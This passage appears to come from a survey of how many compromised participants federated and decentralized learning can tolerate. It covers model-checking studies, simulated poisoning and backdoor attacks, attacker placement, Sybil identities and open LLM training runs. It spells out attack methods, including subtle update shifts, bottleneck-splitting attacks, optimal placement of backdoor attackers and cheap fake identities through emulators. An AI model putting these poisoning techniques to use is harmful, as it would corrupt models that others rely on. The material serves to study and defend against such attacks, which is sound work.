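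The paper describes this as meaning that at least one agent is compromised in every run, but it reports only state counts and running times and doesn't explicitly give the outcome. The formula also counts an agent as compromised while it is still working, so the formula would be true if one agent never finished.

The negative result is easier to accept because an honest agent can return to training after an exchange, and the intruder cannot stop every agent from improving its own model.

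### Why a failed attack is not a successful defence

The negative result means that the intruder has no strategy for keeping every honest agent at or below k, so for each of its strategies there is at least one run in which some honest agent gets above k. This does not show that the honest agents can protect at least one good model, because they may not know how to bring that run about. In the formal model, they could also all skip training, in which case nobody would have a good model even without an attack.

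With imperfect information, it is possible that neither side has a winning strategy. Suppose an honest agent can accept a model from only one of two neighbours, and an intruder has secretly taken over one of them. The agent has no strategy that guarantees a good model, because the intruder may have taken over whichever neighbour the agent chooses. The intruder cannot guarantee a bad model either, because the agent may choose the other neighbour. The agent could guarantee a good model if it knew which neighbour the intruder had taken over.

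The same thing can happen when everything is visible but both sides act at once. In Kurpiewski's carriage example, suppose robot 1's goal is to keep the carriage in place for one step and robot 2's goal is to move it. The carriage moves if one robot pushes while the other waits, and stays if both make the same choice. Neither robot can force the outcome it needs, because each must choose without knowing what the other will do.

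Some conclusions do carry over from the intruder to the honest agents:

| Result of the check | What follows for the honest agents |
|---|---|
| The intruder can hold down all of them | They cannot guarantee even one good model |
| The intruder can hold down at least one | They cannot guarantee a good model for everyone |
| The intruder can do neither | Nothing, because they may have no winning strategy either |
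| They can all get above k whatever the intruder does | This honest group is large enough |

If the hold-down-one result is correct for honest agents, four honest agents out of five are not enough to protect everyone in this ring. That would be consistent with the gossip proofs, in which a ring may not tolerate even one rogue agent.

Only the check in the last row can show that an honest group is large enough, but it is the hardest to run. The impersonator, as printed, makes one real decision, the quality of its model, whereas honest agents decide when to stop gathering, when to stop training and whether to train again. If each of four honest agents had 20 local states with two options in each, they would have 2⁸⁰ joint strategies, or about 10²⁴.

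*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) describes the general problem as ranging from very hard to undecidable, depending on what agents can see and remember. STV therefore approximates the answer. The approximation can be inconclusive, but it never was for the ring. Kurpiewski and colleagues also limit every agent to strategies that depend only on its current local state. With better memory, an intruder or a group of honest agents might succeed where the modelled one failed.

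Mikulski and colleagues propose dividing the problem by checking each agent separately, against a simplified version of its surroundings that can do at least everything the real surroundings can. If the agent has a winning strategy there, that strategy also works in the real system. When each agent has its own goal, the strategies can be combined into one for the group. In a voting example, this raised the limit from four voters to six. The goal that every honest participant gets above k also consists of one goal per participant, so the method might suit the threshold question, but they did not test it on learning.

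### Larger networks and simpler questions

In *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction* (2024), Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski gave up searching for strategies so that they could check larger systems. They used formulas about every possible run, which are much easier to check. If such a formula is true, the property holds whatever the intruder does, but the formula is true only if the property also holds whatever the honest agents do.

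The study covered 27 versions of the system, combining three networks, three merging rules and three attacker settings. The networks were a ring, a tree in which models travel down from the root, and a "reversed cascade" in which each agent receives models from all agents with lower numbers. The quality of a merged model was the minimum, average or maximum of the two original models' qualities. The attacker was an impersonator, a man in the middle or absent.

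They checked three properties:

- **No deadlock:** the system never gets stuck. The printed formula begins with "false implies", which would make it true of any system, so they presumably checked "true implies".
- **Eventual success:** in every run, the average quality rises above 0 at some point.
- **Success after good training:** if all honest agents train well, their average quality rises above 0 at some point.

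The eventual success property failed in every version, including those without an attacker. This is unsurprising because the agents can all skip training, in which case quality never rises.

The other two properties held except in some systems with a single agent. The paper describes these as exceptions to the first and second properties, but its next paragraph says the second failed everywhere, so "second" is almost certainly a mistake for "third". The exceptions then make sense, because if an impersonator replaces the only agent, no honest agent is left whose quality could rise. The remaining exceptions were deadlocks in a tree with one agent.

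The third property only requires the average quality to rise above 0 at some point, which happens as soon as one honest agent has a quality of 1. An attacker who pushed quality back to 0 after each exchange would not necessarily violate it, so the property is much weaker than a guarantee that good training defeats an attacker.

Jamroga and colleagues checked larger systems by removing variables from the model. Removing the variable for how much data an agent has gathered, for example, merges states that differ only in that amount. The simplified system allows every run of the original and possibly others. A property that holds in every run of the simplified system therefore also holds in the original, but a failure in the simplified system may come from a run that the original does not allow.

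For a four-agent ring with averaging and no attacker, this reduced about 25.2 million states to 1,995.

| Study | Intruder | Largest full system | Largest simplified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurpiewski and colleagues | Program searches for a strategy | 5 agents | none |
| Jamroga and Kim | Always sends the lowest quality | 5 agents | 7 agents |
| Jamroga and colleagues | Absent, or free to make any permitted move | 4 agents | 8 or 9 agents |

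The limit in the last row was eight agents for deadlock and nine for success after good training. Jamroga and colleagues know of no general way to extend such results to networks of any size. They mention a common conjecture that if a system has a flaw, a small version will often reveal it. Finding no flaw in a network of eight agents is therefore encouraging, but does not prove that a network of 8,000 is safe.

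Their method could still help answer the threshold question. A researcher could fix the honest agents' behaviour, for example by making them all train well and reject suspicious models, and leave the intruder free. If every run then ended with all honest agents above k, their fixed behaviour would be a winning strategy. Otherwise, a different strategy might still work. Jamroga and Kim instead fixed the intruder's behaviour and left the honest agents free.

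### Checking a protocol without an attacker

Other researchers have checked the exchange of messages without modelling attacks on the model's quality. Prokić, Ghilezan and colleagues (2023), in *Correct orchestration of Federated Learning generic algorithms*, studied two algorithms from a Python library for small devices, one with a server and one without. They translated the code by hand into CSP (communicating sequential processes), a notation for programs that exchange messages, and checked it with the model checker PAT. Both algorithms always finished and never got stuck.

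The printed versions have three nodes, all honest. They do not model learning, and an update is just the sum of two numbers. The result therefore does not show how many compromised participants the algorithms can tolerate. For the simplest attack, in which a participant stays silent, the code suggests a threshold of zero unless the software adds a time limit. The server waits for a reply from every client before it continues, so one silent client would block it forever. Without a server, each node waits for messages from all the others and has the same weakness.

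The printed model of the version without a server also shows that a check can succeed despite a bug. In the last phase, each node should read an update from both of the other nodes. But the code lowers the number of expected messages each time it reads one, so the node stops after the first update and ignores the second. The model still passes the check because the node finishes without getting stuck.

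### An honest auditor

The Tamarin Prover verifies security protocols against an attacker who can read, replay and forge messages but cannot break the encryption. It reasons about rules instead of listing every state, so its proofs can extend beyond a few rounds. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) used it to study a privacy threat from a dishonest server.

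The protected training method uses secure hardware on the server to add privacy noise to each combined update. Each round's noise is related to the noise in earlier rounds. A dishonest server could save a copy of the hardware's state and run the same round twice, once with the victim and once with only its accomplices. Subtracting one result from the other would remove the common noise and expose the victim's update.

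To prevent this, the hardware picks a random group of participants as auditors in each round. An honest auditor signs only one continuation of a given state, and the round cannot proceed without enough signatures. Takagi and Hasegawa proved with Tamarin that two different updates can never follow from the same state, even if the server replays old states.

The proof represents the whole group of auditors as one honest auditor, but in practice one honest auditor is not always enough. Suppose two of three auditors must sign each round, and one of the three is corrupt. The corrupt auditor can sign two versions of a round, while each honest auditor signs a different one. Both versions then have the required two signatures, although two thirds of the auditors are honest.

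If there are m auditors and the hardware requires s signatures, any two sets of signatures share at least 2s − m auditors, and the protection can fail if that many are corrupt. If more than m − s auditors drop out, the round cannot proceed. Requiring more signatures therefore makes cheating harder but interruptions more likely. When corruption and dropout are equally common, the best balance is to require signatures from about two thirds of the auditors.

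Takagi and Hasegawa calculate the remaining risk outside Tamarin. If 10% of participants are corrupt and 10% of those available drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the risk of a privacy failure and the risk of an interruption each to at most one in 100 million over 10,000 rounds. The calculation assumes a population of ten million, but population size makes little difference.

This threshold for honest participants protects privacy but not the model's accuracy, because corrupt participants can still send false updates, as they can with the verifiable aggregation described earlier.

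### What a quality of 0, 1 or 2 can represent

Representing each learned model as a small whole number is enough to check some properties of a protocol, such as whether an agent can get stuck, whether a poor model can overwrite a better one and whether one intruder can reach everybody. If the check finds a problem, the sequence of moves that caused it gives engineers something specific to fix.

But the quality number leaves out most of what determines the thresholds in the mathematical proofs. If quality 2 means more than 80% accuracy, for example, an attacker can lower accuracy from 95% to 81%, or insert a backdoor, without changing the quality. There is also no measure of how much the honest agents' data differ.

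The merging rules are also rough approximations of what happens when real models are merged. Two hospitals may each have a model that works well for their own patients, but averaging the parameters can produce a model that works for neither. The maximum rule would still give the merged model the quality of the better original.

Deception is also missing from the code. Kurpiewski and colleagues describe an impersonator that exaggerates the quality of its model so that the next agent accepts it, but their code gives each agent a single number for both the claimed and the true quality. If the impersonator falsely claims a quality of 2, the victim merges a model that really has a quality of 2. Under the maximum rule, the lie would improve the victim's model. Representing the attack properly would require separate variables for the claimed and true quality.

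More detail would make the systems larger. With five agents, going from three quality levels to ten would multiply the number of possible combinations by about 400, and adding a second variable for claimed quality would multiply it again.

Researchers have continued to develop the tools. Kurpiewski's 2023 slides set out plans to study networks in which agents trust only certain others, and Kurpiewski's doctoral thesis includes personal AI agents among its case studies. In *STV+FLY*, by Kurpiewski, Kamiński and Jamroga, the checker works on the fly. Jamroga and Kurpiewski present a branch for systems with random behaviour, which could suit the networks described earlier in which participants draw random peers every round.

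## Experiments with simulated attackers

Simulated attacks include the parameters and data that model checking leaves out. The researcher trains a real model, but the participants are all programs on the researcher's own machines, and some of them carry out an attack instead of training honestly.

### How researchers set up a test

In most tests, researchers divide a public data set among simulated participants, make a chosen number of them malicious, and measure the finished model's accuracy on examples not used in training. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, simulated 200 participants, 10% to 40% of them malicious. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the small photographs mentioned earlier. They ran five attacks against their own method, ten other defences and plain averaging,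 and repeated each test five times.

A public data set isn't divided among participants, so the researcher has to create the differences between them. Parsa and colleagues sorted participants into ten groups, one for each class, and assigned each image to the group for its class with probability q. With q = 0.9, about nine in ten images in the group for the digit 3 are 3s. Another common method draws each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A lower α makes the mixes more uneven, so participants differ more.

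In Parsa and colleagues' method, the server learns a weight for each participant along with the model and limits how many participants can have a weight above zero. When 40% of participants mislabelled their CIFAR-10 images and q was 0.6, the method reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best of the other defences.

One kind of mislabelling by 40% of participants did not ruin the model in this test, but another attack by the same share might, so the result does not establish that 40% is safe. A successful attack is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one, because it proves that the defence can fail under the conditions of the test.

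### Attacks on the aggregation rule

The simplest attack reverses updates. Suppose seven honest participants send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1. If three attackers each send −3, the mean of all ten is −0.2, and the model moves the wrong way. Krum still outputs 1.0 under this crude attack.

In a subtler attack, the compromised nodes hide a small shift by estimating how much honest messages vary and sending a value near the edge of that range. If all three send 0.7, Krum outputs 0.8 instead of 1.0. This error of 0.2 is small, but the nodes can push in the same direction in every round.

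Rogues can also imitate an honest participant. In the example, three rogues who copy the honest participant that sent 0.7 do exactly the same damage. The server in effect counts that participant's data four times. This matters most when participants' data differ, because the copied participant may have data from only one class.

### The failure at one quarter

Allouah and colleagues tested reversed updates on an extreme split of MNIST, in which each participant had examples of only one digit. Ten honest participants trained a simple linear classifier alongside one to nine compromised ones. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were compromised.

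With so few participants, the test can locate the point of failure only roughly. Three compromised participants out of 13 is 23%, and four out of 14 is 29%. The theoretical limit of 1/(2 + B²) falls between these if B² is between about 1.5 and 2.3. The result therefore fits the theory, but it doesn't test the formula precisely because B is hard to measure.

The failure also came from only one attack. If B² is about 2, none of the four combinations has a guarantee at 23%, so a better attack might have succeeded with fewer compromised participants.

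Training can sometimes succeed when more than a quarter of the participants are compromised. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest participants each held one data point from a small regression problem, and three compromised participants, 30% of the total, tried four different attacks. Training with mixing and the trimmed mean still succeeded.

They also tested whether the theory predicts the size of the error. For least-squares regression they could calculate the curvatures exactly, so their proof gave a numerical limit on how far the final loss could exceed its minimum. The limit is 3κ/μ times the average squared length of the honest gradients at the best model. They compared this limit with the measured loss for 20 honest participants and between one and 19 compromised ones.

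The prediction was most reliable when few participants were compromised. When more than a quarter were compromised, the predicted limit exceeded the loss before training, so it was uninformative. The predicted and measured curves still had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. Allouah and colleagues therefore suspect that the proof describes how the error grows but overstates its size by a constant factor.

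### Splitting a network at its bottleneck

Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack for networks without a server. It uses the eigenvector for μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest network. This eigenvector assigns each honest participant a number whose sign shows which side of the network's main bottleneck the participant is on. The compromised participants then push the two sides' models apart.

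Suppose the models on one side average 10 and those on the other average 0. Honest gossip would move both sides towards 5. The attackers instead send each participant on the first side a value slightly above its own, and each participant on the second side a value slightly below its own. These messages counteract the influence of honest messages crossing the bottleneck, without standing out from them.

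Gaucher and colleagues also strengthened older attacks. An earlier test built its false messages around the average of all the honest models. In a sparse network, this average can be far from any model in a participant's neighbourhood, which makes the false messages easy to discard. Gaucher and colleagues instead started from the victim's own model and searched for the attack strength that would cause the largest error for each victim.

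One experiment used a network with two groups of 13 honest participants. Each participant was linked to everyone else in their own group and to eight members of the other. The network's μ2 is 16, so no guarantee based on b and μ2 can cover eight or more compromised neighbours per honest participant. The proven guarantees for practical rules cover far fewer.

| | Trimming | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
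| Most compromised neighbours the guarantee covers | 1 | 3 |
| MNIST, 6 compromised neighbours | Failed under the bottleneck attack | Survived |
| CIFAR-10, 5 compromised neighbours | Failed under the bottleneck attack | Failed under the reversal attack |
| Number at which no such guarantee is possible | 8 | 8 |

All the failures occurred at levels of compromise above those the rule is guaranteed to withstand but below the theoretical limit, a range where the theory allows failure. In the MNIST test, six of each honest participant's 26 neighbours (23%) were compromised. Trimming withstood the attacks that ignored the shape of the network, so it would have looked safe at that share if the test had left out the bottleneck attack.

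Clipping worked with six compromised neighbours on MNIST but failed with five on CIFAR-10, although the honest network was the same. The outcome therefore also depends on the data and the model. The CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run, so it is weaker evidence than repeated runs would provide.

In further CIFAR-10 tests, Gaucher and colleagues found that attacks designed to make honest nodes' models diverge from one another could change the training loss without a matching change in test accuracy. A study that reports only accuracy could therefore miss this damage.

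### Where the compromised participants sit

In a sparse network, it also matters which participants are compromised. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) reviewed earlier tests and found no common practice for placing attackers. Some researchers placed them at random, while others chose well-connected participants, positions that suited a particular example, or the last few participants on the list.

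Gabrielli and Tolomei instead assume the attacker can choose which participants to compromise. They score each possible set of compromised participants by how much of its influence reaches the honest ones during training. The calculation follows the weights that participants give their neighbours from round to round, so it requires no training runs.

For example, suppose A, B and C form a line, and each link has a weight of one third. If B is compromised, A and C each receive one third of their new model from B in every round, for an average exposure of 0.67 over two rounds. If A is compromised instead, B receives one third from A in each round, but C receives nothing in the first round and one ninth in the second, through B. The average exposure is then 0.39, so the attacker should choose B.

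There are more than two million possible sets of five compromised participants in a network of 50. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore add participants one at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most, and then swap members as long as a swap improves it. They tested the resulting sets on MNIST with six kinds of network, in which each participant had four or five neighbours on average. The table compares random placement with the sets they found, averaged over five runs.

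| Network | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, chosen | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 39% | 44% |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41% | 45% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 14.1 | 20.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27% | 65% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17% | 61% |
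| Links between nearby participants | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32% | 49% |

In every case, only 10% of the participants were compromised. Where they were placed made little difference in the two networks of tight groups, where positions are similar, but it more than tripled the backdoor's success in the core-and-periphery network. Simply choosing the participants with the most links worked well in networks with hubs, but did slightly worse than random placement in the network based on distance, at 29%.

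These tests used plain averaging, so Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, a defence in which each participant rejects models that are too far from its own. They copied two networks from BALANCE's original evaluation, each with 20 participants, four of them compromised. With the attackers in their original positions, a backdoor succeeded on 39.2% of inputs in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the four attackers to better positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. BALANCE could make the backdoor more successful than it was under plain averaging.

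The original tests therefore greatly overstated how well BALANCE resists a well-placed minority of 20%. This result assumes an attacker who knows the whole network and can compromise any participant. Random placement is a more realistic test if machines fail through random faults, or if the attacker has to settle for the participants that are easiest to compromise.

### Two defences from 2026

*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on a ring of 100 participants, 33 of them compromised. Random noise also corrupted every transmitted model, as can happen over a poor wireless connection. The defence reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, while Basil, an older method, reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, the defence reached 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil reached 10.0% to 30.5%.

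Each participant in the ring receives models from the 66 participants before it, so the network is much less sparse than an ordinary ring. Since 33 participants are compromised in total, at least 33 of those models come from honest ones. Each participant first rejects models that have an unusually large change in a single parameter. It then tests the rest on its own data and averages the 33 with the lowest loss.

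Most of the gap in these figures seems to come from the noise rather than from the new method tolerating more attackers. Basil rejected all the random models that compromised participants sent, and its accuracy declined in much the same way when nobody attacked. It uses only one received model at a time, so the noise builds up, whereas averaging 33 models cancels most of it. On MNIST, Basil without noise did about as well as the new method with noise, despite the 33 attackers.

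Sinha and colleagues also used only two attacks, and their screening step closely matches one of them, a large change to a single parameter. The step divides the largest change in any parameter by the typical change and rejects the model if the ratio is above about 12. For their MNIST model, ordinary noise gives a ratio of about 5, and a change to one parameter can give about 300. But if an attacker spread the change evenly over 1,000 parameters, the ratio would be only about 9 and the model would pass, although the test on the participant's own data might still catch it.

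*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a defence against backdoors in networks without a server. In its tests with no defence, a single attacker among 16 participants planted a backdoor that succeeded on more than 60% of inputs on average, and on more than 80% for participants directly linked to the attacker.

In ARGUS, each participant searches every model it receives for a small mark that would make the model choose a particular class. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they have found a similar mark. It rejects the model only if enough of them have. Participants eventually stop training with neighbours that repeatedly send suspicious models.

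The second opinion matters because an honest participant with unusual data can look suspicious. A participant whose pictures are mostly of cats may send a model that leans towards "cat", and a neighbour may mistake this for a backdoor. Neighbours who examine a real backdoor tend to find the same mark, whereas false alarms produce different, random-looking marks. When participants' data differed strongly, participants who searched without consultation rejected 82% of all models, compared with 14% with consultation.

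Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS with two attackers among 16 participants, each with three neighbours. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data (α = 0.5) and for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. "Perfect knowledge" is a hypothetical defence that rejects all the attackers' models and no others.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 backdoor success | FEMNIST accuracy | FEMNIST backdoor success |
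|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 99.8% |
| MultiKrum | 47.4% | 15.1% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 53.3% | 1.7% | 72.8% | 0.0% |
| Perfect knowledge | 54.7% | 0.1% | 73.5% | 0.0% |

ARGUS was clearly better on CIFAR-10, but the much older MultiKrum did just as well on FEMNIST. Biswas and colleagues suggest that because the attackers ignored the honest participants' models to preserve their backdoor, their own models drifted far enough from the rest for MultiKrum to reject them. An attacker whose model stayed closer to the others might get past MultiKrum more often, though perhaps with a weaker backdoor.

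If one confirmation is enough to reject a model, ARGUS needs every participant to have at least two honest neighbours. Attackers who surround a participant can therefore defeat the method locally, however many honest participants there are elsewhere. ARGUS also looks only for small marks, so it does not cover backdoors that need no mark.

### From small simulations to large models

Most of these models are tiny. The linear classifier in Allouah and colleagues' MNIST test has fewer than 8,000 parameters, and the network in Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests has about 100,000. The language models in the poisoning experiments described earlier have between 600 million and 13 billion.

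A model's size can change how well a defence works. Suppose honest messages vary by about 0.01 in each parameter. With 100 parameters, an honest message is typically about 0.1 away from the average, so a rogue message that changes one parameter by 5 is easy to spot. With a million parameters, the typical honest distance is about 10. The same rogue message is then closer to the average than most honest ones, and a rule that selects messages by distance would favour it. In real models the variation per parameter may shrink as the model grows, so the effect could be smaller, but tests on small models cannot show whether it is.

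Artificial splits cause a similar problem, because the researcher decides how different the participants are. Parsa and colleagues found that under a combined attack, the accuracy of a rule based on the geometric median fell by more than 31% when they made the MNIST split more uneven. When Biswas and colleagues lowered α from 0.5 to 0.25, backdoor success under ARGUS rose from 1.7% to 6.9%. Neither setting comes from measurements of a real network, so it is unclear which result a hospital group should expect.

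Simulations also often give the defence information that a real server would lack. Sinha and colleagues' method uses the maximum number of attackers to decide how many models to collect and average. If that maximum were set at 33 but there were actually 40 attackers, a participant could receive 40 compromised models and only 26 honest ones. The participant would still try to average 33 models, so at least seven would be compromised unless the screening step removed them. Researchers also choose how many attackers to simulate, and shares of 10% to 40% may be far higher than an attacker could achieve in a deployed system.

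## Evidence from deployed systems

Whether a system that tolerates 20% compromised participants is safe depends on the share an attacker can compromise. In proofs and simulations, this share is assumed. In practice, it depends on how much money or effort an attacker needs to take over a real participant or add a false one, which varies greatly between phones, hospitals and open networks.

### How many phones an attacker can take over

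Early research assumed that a very large share of participants were compromised. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this share was up to 25% in work on leading attacks and up to 50% in work on defences. For Google's phone keyboard, which had about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones.

One proposal, based on surveys and discussions among experts, sets much lower limits. It suggests that an attacker might corrupt the training data on 0.1% of phones and control the updates sent by 0.01%. The second figure is lower because the attacker has to break into each phone's software. Out of a billion phones, 0.1% is still a million and 0.01% is 100,000. Buying 100,000 cheap phones at about $25 each would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code working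 as the app changed. Anyone with that much access could instead steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

They then simulated attacks at these levels against plain averaging, with the following effects on accuracy:

| Data set | No attack | False data, 0.1% of participants | False updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
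| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems too strong for the last column, where one compromised participant in 10,000 lowered the accuracy of two of the three models by nine or ten percentage points.

Norm bounding, a simple defence that clips every update to a fixed maximum length, protected the model about as well as more complicated robust rules. Under those rules, accuracy usually fell by less than 1% even when 1% of participants were compromised. Limiting how many examples each phone can contribute also worked well against false data.

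If only 0.1% of phones are compromised, it hardly matters whether the maximum tolerable share is one half or one third. That is below even the pessimistic threshold of 0.5% calculated earlier for a problem with very uneven curvature.

In a small group of organisations, each compromised member makes up a large share of the total, so one compromised hospital among ten is 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a takeover like this unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

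### Later replies

Some later researchers accepted these limits. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed for the settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues called practical. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that large compromised shares are unrealistic. In their example, a server picks ten of 100 participants each round. An attacker who wants at least four of the ten in 99% of rounds must control about 70 of the 100. Far fewer would be enough for an attacker who needs four only in an occasional round.

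Chen and colleagues also found that several attacks became weaker or less stable under practical conditions. Commercial developers seem to take a similar view of the risk. Of the nine industry platforms Chen and colleagues list, only those from IBM and Alibaba include robust rules such as Krum. The list covers what the software offers, so operators may have added their own defences.

Even an attacker with many hacked phones would have trouble coordinating them. *XFED* (2026) notes that phones join and leave unpredictably, and that a central command server would be a single point of failure for the attacker. It therefore studies compromised participants that do not collude, a weaker threat than the one most proofs assume.

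The main objection to the low figures is that an attacker may not need to hack any phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already blocks fake accounts, and argue that a company should be able to do this before it deploys federated learning. *MPAF* (2022) assumes instead that fake accounts can join. Free emulators imitate phones in software, one computer can run many of them, and the attacker fully controls each one. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls this a realistic threat. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake participant for every five genuine ones, or a sixth of the total. This share is also an assumption, and a service that checks devices carefully might admit far fewer fakes.

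### One attacker with many identities

Adding fake phones is a form of the Sybil attack mentioned earlier. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) explains that this undermines a threshold based on counting participants because, if every participant has equal influence, an attacker with enough identities can prevail however many honest participants there are. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an early experiment in which two Sybils made a model read the digit 1 as a 7.

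The threshold then determines how much an attacker must spend. With H honest participants, an attacker needs H · s/(1 − s) false identities to reach a share s of the total. Against 10,000 honest participants, that is about 1,100 identities for a tenth, 5,000 for a third and 10,000 for a half. If each identity requires a $25 phone, reaching half costs $250,000. If emulators work in place of phones, it costs little more than a few computers.

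FoolsGold, the defence proposed in the 2018 paper, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are similar. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested it with ten honest hospitals and up to 15 Sybils. The score was the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the Sybils sent identical updates, FoolsGold ignored them and the score stayed at 0.888, almost the same as without an attack. When each Sybil added its own random noise, the honest hospitals became the most similar group, and FoolsGold reduced their influence instead.

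The tests also included a defence that caps the length of each update at the median. It still worked with ten Sybils because the implementation took the lower of the two middle lengths, which belonged to an honest hospital. With 15 Sybils, the median came from a Sybil and the score fell to 0.435.

Other defences make identities harder to obtain. A group of hospitals can verify each member's legal identity, although a verified hospital can still submit false data. Phone makers can provide attestation, a signed statement that an app is running unmodified on a genuine device. An attacker must then buy a phone for each identity or pay for a way to fool the check, rather than just run an emulator. Some networks require a stake, a deposit that a participant can lose for misbehaving. If each participant's influence is proportional to its deposit, an attacker's influence depends on its share of the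 total money staked, and splitting that money among many identities brings no advantage.

### Language models trained by strangers

Open training runs are the best test of these substitutes. The first large runs over the internet, including Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience on Nous Research's network, admitted only approved participants. Four runs from 2025 and 2026 admitted participants without approval, but each reserved some tasks for trusted parties.

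| Run | Parameters | Who could join | Main check | Who had to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (2025) | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Whether an update lowers the loss | Validators |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Anyone, to generate answers only | Recalculating a sample of answers | Training cluster and validators |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Anyone with enough hardware | Whether an update lowers the loss | Validator |
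| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to 60 machines at once | Genuine software and adequate hardware | Operator of the first and last layers and of the averaging |

Templar-1B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its scoring system, Gauntlet. Validators, the machines that judge contributions, measure how much a participant's update lowers the loss on a random sample of data. They also give each participant its own data to train on. If an update lowers the loss no more on the assigned data than on random data, this suggests that the participant copied someone else's work.

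Gauntlet discourages Sybils by making pay proportional to the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score. Suppose someone can run either one strong participant that scores 10 above the lowest or ten weak ones that each score 1 above it. The strong one earns 100 units, while the ten weak ones earn 10 units in total. This discourages people who want to be paid, but a saboteur may not care about the money.

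Each round, the model used updates from the 15 best-rated participants, but validators could run the loss test on only five. At least ten updates per round therefore went into the model based on earlier scores and checks that took less computation, such as whether the updates arrived on time. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with a good record could send one harmful update before its rating fell. To limit the damage, they scaled all updates to the same length. They report that this greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants, but they do not say how many there were.

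Covenant-72B used the same scoring system for a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 processors, a high-end Nvidia chip. An attacker who did the real computing would need 80 of these chips to fill half of the 20 places in a round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs used, so 31% were left out. This is an upper limit on the share rejected as faulty, because the organisers deliberately kept more participants active than they needed and capped each round at 20. Reasons for rejection included poor quality and suspected copying, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

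*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that didn't need an honest majority because validators could check the work done by strangers. Participants used the current model to answer mathematics and coding problems, and a trusted cluster calculated the updates. Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal values, which a validator could recalculate up to 100 times faster than the participant had generated the answer.

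A formula assigned problems to participants, so they could not choose easy ones. Validators checked only a random sample of the work, but a participant that failed a check lost its deposit and its place. If validators checked 10% of submissions, for example, a participant that cheated on 50 of them would have about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping detection. The untrusted participants still did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster.

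Pluralis-8B had the strictest limits on joining. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operator checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, and issued credentials that it could decline to renew. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part. The system refused 99.98% of 3.33 million requests to join, but 89% of the refusals came when the run was full and 10.5% were for malformed requests. The rest, fewer than 17,000, had causes that included outdated software, closed network ports and modified software.

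The requests came from only 612 internet addresses, some of which sent thousands. Limiting the number of places stops an attacker from adding unlimited identities, but it may also favour whoever asks most often.

Once inside, a participant could have had considerable influence. The system averaged the machines' parameters, weighting each machine by the number of examples it reported. Averaging can't tolerate even one compromised machine, so safety depended on the software check and on monitoring. The model was split into seven groups of layers, and each machine trained only one group. In each of the five groups open to outsiders, about 12 outside machines worked beside four of the operator's. Eight colluding machines in one group would have made up half of it, although they were only 13% of all outside participants. The operator assigned machines to groups, which made it harder for colluding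 machines to get into the same one.

Many of the same researchers have tested a defence for this kind of split model. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted verifiers to compare each machine's output with a running average for its group and ban machines that repeatedly deviate. The method assumes that fewer than half of the machines in each group are malicious and that honest participants hold the first and last layers. In simulations, it caught most harmful attacks, and those it missed did little damage.

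### When many participants fail together

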